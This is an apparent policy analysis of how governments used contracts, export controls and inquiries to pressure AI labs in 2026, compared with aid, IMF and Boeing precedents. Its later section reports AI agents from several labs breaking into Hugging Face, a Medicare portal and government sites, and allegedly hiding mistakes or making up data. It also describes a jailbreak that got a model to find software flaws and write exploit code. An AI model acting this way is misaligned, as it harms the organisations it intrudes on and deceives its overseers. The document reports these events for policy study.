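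| FASCSA designation | Keep Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged them to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But in early December the court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*. The court had not announced a decision on Anthropic's request by 4 December.

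The surviving designation may also be narrower in practice than it looks. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly.

### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had already stopped using Claude in its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

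These are the company's own estimates, and it had an interest in making them large. It has since said that it lost billions in business because of the exclusion, but no court has confirmed the figure, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian press account, notes. If the true loss was $3 billion, it would have equaled about a fifth of a year's sales at Anthropic's February pace, but less than a fifth of its sales in the third quarter alone.

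Other customers made up some of the difference. In the week after Trump's order, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, many because they agreed with the company's stand. In November Anthropic held a record share sale, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

Lin blocked the harshest parts of the threatened penalty within a month, so Anthropic's growth does not show that the penalty was mild. The ban on all business with military contractors was the most dangerous part for the company, since large firms that sell to the Pentagon also buy AI for ordinary office work. Anthropic's estimate of billions in losses fits the earlier calculation that market access is worth far more to it than the Pentagon award.

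The next lab will probably expect officials to carry out such a threat, which raises π in the worked example, but also expect judges to block part of it, which lowers the expected loss, S. The D.C. Circuit's ruling raises S slightly again because it left one designation in force.

### Commerce and the Pentagon disagree

In early September, a week after Lin's ruling, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was legally correct, because Lin's ruling had not affected the FASCSA designation.

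Lutnick's remarks did not get Anthropic back into the Pentagon, although labs may conclude from them that it is enough to wait for a friendlier department to speak up. Michael repeated his position on 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading. For at least eight months, the official who had argued for the penalty also defended it, and the president did not overrule him.

The government's persistence is surprising. It probably persisted partly because the Pentagon had already replaced Claude and paid most of the cost of changing suppliers, and reversing the decision would have meant paying some of it again. Trump and Hegseth had also committed themselves publicly in language that would make a retreat embarrassing. Schelling described this kind of commitment as a bargaining tactic, although they adopted it only after Anthropic had refused.

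### Obedience, not safety

In court the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause on 27 February would not have prevented the penalties. Michael's hopeful email of 4 March suggests that a deal might still have ended the dispute, but a lab can't be sure from this evidence whether obeying would have preserved Anthropic's support.

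The threat may have worked better on other labs. OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later had to amend the agreement. Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater". It is unclear from published accounts how far OpenAI's final terms differ from those the Pentagon refused Anthropic, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI gave in or negotiated better.

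Either way, the lab that was easier for the customer to work with benefited. In the worked example, a political cut-off could hit any lab, careful or not. Suppose instead that only careful labs face this risk, r, because a department dislikes their limits. If officials detect half of all breaches and punish 60% of those they detect, a careless lab expects to lose 30 of its 100 units of support. A careful lab gives up 10 units to be careful and expects to lose another 100r to a cut-off, so once r passes 20% a lab does better by being careless.

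Contrary to the example's assumption, officials who dislike a lab's limits often won't dislike the precautions that a safety condition would require. A lab could test its models thoroughly and still let the Pentagon use them as it likes, so Anthropic's exclusion gives labs no direct reason to skip tests. It does give them a reason to avoid publicly promising limits that a powerful customer may later want removed.

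### A power that reaches critics

The strongest objection to making support conditional is that a government able to cut off an unsafe lab can also cut off one that criticises it. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic says the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

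Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether "supply chain risk" would also cover a logistics firm that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills. Either could disrupt a military operation without malice, and the majority's reading seems to require nothing more. The firm adds that the judges gave weight to Anthropic's doubts about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, as if disagreement were a sign of danger.

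The critics were not all opponents of the administration. Neil Chilson, a Republican former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the designation "massive overreach" that would hurt the AI industry and the military. A group of former defence and intelligence officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote that Congress had meant the power for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would discourage experts from discussing how AI might cause a catastrophe. That matters for any safety condition, because officials often depend on lab employees to tell them what has gone wrong.

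The Pentagon says it was choosing a reliable supplier. Michael argues that most companies in its supply chain help to make or use weapons, so a product whose terms forbid such work is a risk to that chain. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, a government lawyer told a court that Anthropic might go beyond objecting to a military plan and "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as expected. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that backs Trump's agenda, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

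This is a good argument for buying from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. An army can reasonably refuse a weapon that comes with conditions it doesn't accept. But the Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, without calling Anthropic a security risk. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a Notice & Comment legal blog post on the May hearing, notes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute instead. The argument does even less to justify Hegseth's attempt to stop a contractor from using Claude for payroll work, because a contractor's payroll has no bearing on whether the military's software is reliable.

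Congress could narrow officials' discretion by writing the grounds for withdrawing support into law. Under the present rules, officials used the harshest part of their threat, interference with other customers, against Anthropic. In Lin's judgment, the company's main offence was criticising them in public.

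## Has Washington withdrawn support over a safety failure?

In June 2026, while judges were still considering the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to one of the company's new models and a related one for 18 days because researchers had found a way around the new model's safeguards. That summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from several labs broke into other organisations' systems or misused government websites. Officials responded with inquiries, instructions and a task force, but press accounts of these intrusions don't mention any lab losing a contract, computing power or permission to sell.

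### An order three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to point out software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

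Officials say they tried persuasion before they acted. In a series of tense calls, Dario Amodei argued his case to officials including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

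Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the order a misunderstanding and saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if Amodei refused because he thought the flaw was minor. Members of Congress later asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. If nobody mentioned export controls on those calls, the episode shows that officials were willing to restrict a leading lab, but not how a lab responds to a threat.

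In a letter that arrived on 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in America, including some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

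According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a more specific worry, that the Chinese had already gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation had done so or how.

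The order restricted models that Anthropic had already been offering abroad without a licence, and it took effect the same evening. It probably relied on the power to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has used such "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because earlier letters concerned specific buyers and this one covered every foreigner.

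The power is also easy to use. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models, which avoided a licensing system. An official explained to Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry" (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Lab managers who relied on the executive order to predict what officials would do would have been wrong within two weeks.

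### Was the flaw serious?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the code that demonstrated the exploit. If Anthropic is right, foreigners could have got the same help from a Chinese company the next day.

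But these tests come from the company under suspicion, and they covered only what the report described. They don't address the concern about Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Officials who thought a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos had a reason to act quickly even if the flaw in Fable 5 was trivial.

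Anthropic also objected that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. It said that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This weakens the threat as well as the justification, because if every lab broke the condition, officials would have to choose which one to punish, and labs might reasonably expect them to choose one they disliked.

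On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, who would decide, and whether other labs had received similar letters (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A lab would need the same answers to work out how to avoid a penalty. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress had written into law.

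### Getting permission back

Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 because talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that he also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June he withdrew the rest of the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

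He gave two reasons for lifting it. Commerce had evaluated the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials. The rivalry with China therefore helped justify both the order and its removal. Officials who want to stay ahead may keep a dangerous model from foreigners or let an American company sell it widely, and a lab can't predict which they will do from the rivalry alone.

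Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too, so the new classifier may have prevented little harm. The promises may be more valuable, although Anthropic had been working with CAISI on pre-release testing for nearly two years and might have made some of them anyway.

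The 18-day order was much shorter than the cuts in the worked example, where a penalty shorter than about 1.2 months would not make a lab comply. It still got results because Lutnick had set no end date. Anthropic had to weigh a repair against losing its best models indefinitely, while the government could lift the order as soon as it was satisfied. In the example's invented units, the country would lose at most 6 from 18 days without a lab that adds 10 a month, far below the assumed gain of 25. The actual loss was smaller because Anthropic kept training models.

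Losing the two models for 18 days could easily have cost Anthropic more than losing its Pentagon award, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of sales at that pace, 18 days without them would have cost about $330 million. The one-tenth share is a guess, and the true loss was probably lower because many customers would have switched to Anthropic's older models.

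### Did the order help China?

Critics warned that the order would send foreign customers to Chinese models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some purposes, especially those that anyone can download. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it was never good to have only one option. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and it expected more such cases.

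William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, makes the historical case for this argument in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Strict controls can deprive American companies of the sales that pay for their next products and lead foreign buyers to develop alternatives. His examples are night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. But he thinks loose controls are dangerous too, because a capable competitor can now make much better use of whatever leaks. He correctly expected Anthropic to win the government over with better defences, but doubted that any such fix would last. If he is right, officials will face the same decision after the next jailbreak.

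These are predictions, and none of the critics showed that a Chinese developer had gained customers by the end of June. Leicht himself thought that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Customers who lost Fable 5 could turn to OpenAI, whose best model scored about the same on Epoch AI's index that month. A foreign company choosing a supplier for several years might still take the interruption into account. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) blames the administration's volatility, which it says undercuts safety and governance worldwide. Foreign customers could plan more easily around a known rule than around an unexpected letter.

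Graylin and Rosenwasser argue on the legal site Lawfare that export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading, but that America could regulate it better at home without stifling competition. Export controls are even less useful when a lab's own systems cause harm in America, as they did that summer.

### Agents that went too far

The worst incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR, an independent evaluation group, later reviewed the breach. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, OpenAI's investigation also found at least six other attempted breaches, as well as cases in which its systems allegedly hid mistakes or made up data. Agents built by Anthropic, Meta and Google have also tried to get into the systems of companies, universities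 or government bodies, sometimes successfully.

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, collecting public data from the Census Bureau and reposting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, and that OpenAI had not confirmed this. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems.

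The SEC and the Commerce Department said the agents had reached only public information, and the Education Department found no sign of any effect on its site. Officials had less reason to punish OpenAI over these contacts than over the harm to Hugging Face, a private company.

MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and stop it happening again. He did not say what Anthropic would have lost by ignoring these instructions.

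### Inquiries and a task force

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. An inquiry can lead to penalties and takes a lab time and lawyers to answer, but the lab keeps its contracts, leases and permission to sell in the meantime.

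On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. Under its reported charter, it is to consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to advise on the consequences of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

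The force's membership makes it hard to predict how firm it will be. One vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who argued for excluding Anthropic, and another is the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Sacks, who opposes a slowdown, takes part from outside government and will lead a study of AI's risks. The first meeting set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure and law enforcement. Afterwards, Clayton said that America needed to "stay ahead" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

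In October, Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", but he also wanted to avoid holding companies back. So far the force relies on the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. Two House Democrats, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce enforceable protections.

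The Justice Department created its own task force in November, but it targets foreigners and fraudsters who misuse American AI, not labs whose agents misbehave. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, expects the new Democratic Congress to start investigations that make close ties to Trump look like a poor business decision. Congress could then put more pressure on labs than the administration has.

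The accounts of these incidents describe no case in which an agency cancelled a contract, took back computing power or withdrew permission to sell because of an intrusion. This is only weak evidence that none did, because agencies can let a contract lapse quietly and Commerce doesn't publish its "is informed" letters. Public information suggests that support for OpenAI continued, since the company signed its Ohio lease in August, a month after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI paused training twice, but nobody in government is known to have ordered it to.

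### Australia had no lab to protect

OpenAI's agents also intruded on a government with no leading lab of its own. In June, one entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. The company said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

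If the rivalry with China makes it hard for America to punish OpenAI, Australia should find it easier, because it has no national lead to lose and could buy from Anthropic or Google instead. However, The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language report that covers Albanese's remarks, mentions no contract or permission that Australia withdrew. This is only one news report, and Australia may have acted later or in private.

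If Australia did hold back, it may have been because it had little to threaten OpenAI with. If Australia provides 2% of OpenAI's revenue, which is a guess, a complete ban would cost the company about $200 million of its $10 billion in quarterly sales, while Australian businesses would have to replace tools they use every day. Australia could also expect Washington to object. A state without a lab may therefore be able to make a more believable threat than Washington can, but a much weaker one.

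### Why the responses differed

| | June export controls | Summer intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A way round one model's safeguards | Agents broke into or misused other people's systems |
| What officials feared | Foreign military intelligence would use the models | Harm to companies and government sites |
| Labs involved | Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google |
| How officials found out | Amazon's research, within days | Often from the lab or outside researchers, weeks or months later |
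| Response | Licence requirement for 18 days | Instructions, inquiries and a task force |

The type of harm probably explains part of the difference. Officials could connect the June jailbreak directly to China, so the rivalry gave them a reason to act, whereas an agent that fills in visa forms does not help a foreign power. Blocking foreign customers also would not have stopped the intrusions, since they happened while labs were testing or training their own systems.

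The available law also explains some of the difference between the two cases, but less than it seems to. The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic's exports with one letter, while no comparable power lets an official suspend a lab because its AI agents trespassed on a website. But agencies didn't need a new power to stop buying from OpenAI.

The number of labs involved fits the "too many to fail" problem. If officials had treated every intrusion as a reason to cut off a lab, they would have had to cut off all four, and judging by Epoch AI's June scores, America would have lost its lead. They could have punished only OpenAI, whose breach of Hugging Face was the most serious known, but the company would have asked why the others were not punished.

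Officials may also have had a good reason to be lenient. They depended on labs to report many of the incidents, and a lab that loses support after reporting one will hesitate to report the next. Leniency makes most sense if officials meanwhile make reporting compulsory, which the Super Intelligence Force has so far only agreed to consider. Without a requirement, labs could conclude that they can report late and still keep all their government support, as OpenAI seems to have done in Australia.

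Politics is the hardest explanation to test. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when Commerce acted, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling it out. Officials restricted a leading lab twice in 2026, and both times it was Anthropic. That pattern alone is weak evidence of hostility, because two random picks from five leading labs would land on the same lab one time in five. Sacks said after the June order that the administration valued Anthropic's abilities and that the dispute "should be easily resolved". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce. When Anthropic's agents misused the visa site, officials told the company to help clean up and imposed no known penalty.

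All these explanations fit, and the two cases differ in too many ways for us to tell which mattered most. The June order shows that fear of losing to China won't always protect a leading lab, at least when the penalty is short and the lab can end it. A serious jailbreak at OpenAI or Google would better test whether officials treat labs alike. This could already have happened without other labs hearing of it, because Commerce sends its letters privately.

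## Have governments cut off other recipients they needed against a rival?

Governments have sometimes cut off allies, suppliers and leading companies that they needed, but they have tended to let the most valuable ones back sooner or to make exceptions for anything they could not get elsewhere. Most of the evidence concerns foreign aid, where researchers can compare many countries over decades. An American rocket maker and China's internet companies resemble AI labs more closely, but each is a single case.

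### Aid during and after the Cold War

A donor that makes aid depend on elections or economic reform has the same difficulty as officials who support a lab, because cutting off a useful ally hurts the donor too. During the Cold War, an African ruler who lost American aid could ask the Soviet Union for help, so the United States risked losing him as an ally.

Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that this made donors' threats hard to believe. An earlier study had found that aid made sub-Saharan African countries slightly more democratic between 1975 and 1997, but his reanalysis found the effect only after the Cold War. Similarly, Bearce and Tirone (2010), in *Foreign Aid Effectiveness and the Strategic Goals of Donor Governments*, found that aid was associated with economic reform and faster growth only after 1990, when most Western donors had less to gain strategically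 from giving it.

Both results come from comparing two periods, not from observing a donor make a threat and a recipient doubt it, and a lot changed around 1990. Soviet funding ended, for example, so recipients had fewer alternatives. In the terms of the worked example, the end of the Cold War probably raised both the chance of enforcement (π) and the value of the support at stake (S), and the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

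*Aid Is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2015) gets closer to an answer because its test, which covers 1973 to 2010, distinguishes between recipients by strategic importance after the Cold War. On average, aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War, but strategically important autocracies could still use aid to resist change afterwards. Moscow was no longer bidding for clients by then, so the better explanation is these countries' importance to their donors. They may also have been harder to change for other reasons, such as a powerful army.

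Another explanation for Africa's reforms is that donors supervised aid more closely, which they could do without threatening to cut it. According to *Did aid promote democracy* (2015), donors gave more technical assistance, which they supervise more closely than other aid. This left rulers with less money to hand out to supporters, and they had to concede political rights to their opponents.

Donors did carry out some threats. In the early 1990s they suspended non-humanitarian aid to Kenya and Malawi, and within months both governments accepted that they had to allow opposition parties, according to *Foreign Aid Withdrawals and Suspensions*. Malawi's ruler, Hastings Banda, had used aid to give loyal elites cheap loans, and he gave way quickly when Western aid fell by about 23% (Devpolicy, 2018). But the Soviet threat had gone by then, so donors risked little by pressuring either country.

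Later withdrawals were not always about reform. In December 2013 the American aid agency cancelled $32 million in aid to Ecuador as relations with its president, Rafael Correa, worsened. Cutting off an unfriendly government is easy, and a friendly one can learn little from it about what would happen if it broke a condition of its own aid.

Swedlund (2017), in *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?*, points out that donors often suspend aid to strategically important countries and respond differently to different offences in the same country. She surveyed donor officials with a list experiment, a method for getting honest answers to awkward questions. Some people see a short list of statements, and others see the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many they agree with, so the difference between the two averages shows how common the sensitive view is.

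Swedlund concluded that whether a donor suspends aid also depends on the incentives of the agency that gives it, including how the agency is organised and what else it funds in the country, according to her profile on Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of political scientists. The same is probably true of AI. The Energy Department runs OpenAI's models on its own supercomputers and would lose a tool by cutting the company off, while the Federal Trade Commission would lose nothing.

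When donors cannot credibly make a threat because carrying it out would harm their own interests, they can instead spend aid on strengthening political institutions that restrain state violence from within (Corwin 2023, *Coercive and catalytic strategies for human rights promotion*). Officials who could not credibly threaten a lab might similarly pay for better security or testing inside it, but the lab would then get more support after a failure, like the firms with soft budgets.

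### How long the IMF stays firm

The length of each suspension is a better measure of a donor's firmness than the number of suspensions. If a threat works, the donor never has to carry it out, and a country that fears no lasting punishment may be suspended repeatedly.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble if they promise reforms. It pays in instalments and stops when a government misses its targets. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000 and recorded how long each one waited before it could draw on IMF money again.

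Politics plays little part in the IMF's decision to stop paying a country. Payments usually stop automatically when the country misses a target, without discussion by senior management or the Executive Board, which represents member governments. IMF researchers found that missed targets interrupted 70% of the Fund's programmes at some point in the 1990s. Politics matters when the IMF decides whether to resume payments, because the Board has to approve them and can relax the targets first. In Stone's data, a steep fall in a country's currency reserves helped predict when the IMF would stop paying, but not when it would start again.

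Ties to a major power predicted the length of a suspension much better.

| Tie to a major power | Best estimate of the effect on a suspension | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most US aid, compared with least | Under 6 months instead of almost 24 | At least 4.7 months shorter |
| Membership of the CFA franc zone, a currency union backed by France | Almost 17 months shorter | At least 6 months shorter |
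| Membership of the Commonwealth | A year shorter | Two weeks to two years shorter |
| Voting most like France at the United Nations, compared with least | Not stated | Over 7 months shorter |

The first row needs careful reading because Egypt is at the top of the aid scale. It received about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, more than 60 times the $32 million average that Stone used for comparison. A more ordinary difference in American aid, one standard deviation, changed the length of a suspension by between less than a month and 3.5 months. Egypt, America's closest partner in Africa, therefore got very generous treatment, but suspensions were only modestly shorter for less favored partners.

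Stone tested whether large economies got gentler treatment because their collapse would hurt their neighbours. He used the size of each country's quota, its financial stake in the IMF, and found no effect. Aid from France or Britain made no difference either. He concluded that American aid was a measure of the recipient's political influence in Washington, which then acted on the recipient's behalf.

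Stone was also testing the economist Roland Vaubel's older explanation, that the IMF's staff like to lend because lending justifies their budget. If Vaubel were right, the IMF would be firmest where the donor governments have the strongest interests and supervise it most closely. Stone found that it was most lenient there. In his model, the IMF gains the same reputation for firmness whichever country it punishes, but punishing an important one has greater drawbacks. Officials in the worked example give way to a hard-to-replace lab for the same reason.

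Short suspensions should make threats less effective, and the IMF data support this for American aid. Countries that received no American aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its aid was highest. Stone found no clear sign that members of the CFA zone or the Commonwealth breached IMF conditions more often. The evidence that friends of major powers are punished lightly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they commit more breaches as a result.

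The size of the discount would strongly affect whether a lab complies. In the worked example, a lab complies if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 20%. If the threat were a 24-month cut but the lab expected to get its support back after six months, that threshold would rise to 80%.

Stone also examined the usual excuse for leniency, that firmness would bring down a friendly government. He found no evidence that countries in good standing with the IMF had fewer coups. Cabinet governments did last longer when their programmes were in good standing, probably by more than a year, but an ordinary change of government does far less damage than a coup. Warnings that America would lose the AI race by suspending one lab need testing against evidence too, and Epoch AI's June 2026 scores suggest that the immediate loss would have been small.

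Many critics of the IMF wanted to limit its discretion with rigid rules. Stone thought this would make things worse and recommended making the IMF more independent of donor governments, because the rules for stopping payments already worked and donors interfered after payments had stopped. A rule that automatically suspended support for an AI lab would have the same weakness if the White House could decide when to restore it.

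Favoured borrowers may have an advantage even before they break a condition. In a later working paper, Ferry and Zeitz found that countries that matter more to the IMF's main shareholders need fewer rounds of negotiation to get a loan.

### Boeing's 20 months

A defence supplier is a closer comparison to a frontier AI lab than a poor country is, because the government is also its customer. In 1998 the US Air Force divided its next satellite launches between two companies, giving 19 to Boeing and seven to Lockheed Martin. It later discovered that Boeing had thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition.

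On 24 July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new government contracts. It also moved seven of Boeing's launches to Lockheed and disqualified Boeing from three new ones, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003). Peter Teets, the under secretary responsible, said he hoped all contractors would "take note", so he was counting on the deterrent effect labeled R in the worked example.

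Boeing was harder to replace on the West Coast, where Lockheed had no suitable launch pad. The Air Force let Lockheed upgrade one in California, at a cost of $220 million, and offered to help, but the pad would not be ready for a spy satellite that had to launch from there in 2005. So on 30 September, about ten weeks into the suspension, the Air Force bought that launch from Boeing. U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (2003) calls this a "compelling need exception", made because no other company could do the job. The Air Force had also waived the suspension in August, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003).

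In December the Air Force needed another spy satellite launch, this time from Florida. It gave the contract to Lockheed without a competition because Boeing was ineligible, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Officials announce EELV contract award* (2003). Lockheed could do the work this time, and officials enforced Boeing's suspension. Less than three months earlier, they had lifted it for a single contract when the same intelligence agency needed a launch that Lockheed could not provide.

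Despite the exceptions, the suspension lasted 20 months rather than the 60 to 90 days officials had intended, the longest ever for a major American defence contractor, according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. A second scandal probably made officials less forgiving. In November 2003 Boeing fired its finance chief for discussing a job with an Air Force official while she was still overseeing the company's contracts.

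The long suspension did Boeing less harm than it might have, and less than the loss of ten launches at the start. In autumn 2003 the Air Force expected to hold a competition within months for 15 to 20 launches, which industry analysts valued at about $1 billion. When the suspension ended in March 2005, Boeing could still compete for the next 18 to 24 launches, with awards due in early 2006, according to SpaceNews' *U.S. Air Force Lifts Boeing Suspension With Conditions*. This was apparently the same purchase, delayed.

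Teets justified lifting the suspension by saying that Boeing had reformed and that the country needed two working launch systems in case one failed. The government could punish Boeing because it had a second supplier, but it stopped partly because it wanted to keep both. Officials who punish an AI lab may face the same choice if the lab starts to fall behind and they want it to remain a competitor.

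The Air Force kept some control over Boeing after lifting the suspension. Boeing had to accept a retired general as an outside compliance officer, who would report to the Air Force. According to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*, officials could reinstate the suspension if a court convicted Boeing or new evidence came to light. These terms preserved the threat of suspension with little effort, but the threat was already weaker because the Air Force had just said how much it wanted Boeing back.

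Boeing's suspension covered only its rocket units, and the rest of the company went on selling to the Pentagon. Federal rules generally allow an agency to bar a supplier for up to three years, but by 2005 no major defence contractor had been excluded for longer than 20 months. This suggests that agencies spare big contractors, but establishing that they generally do would require comparing how often they suspend large and small firms for similar offences.

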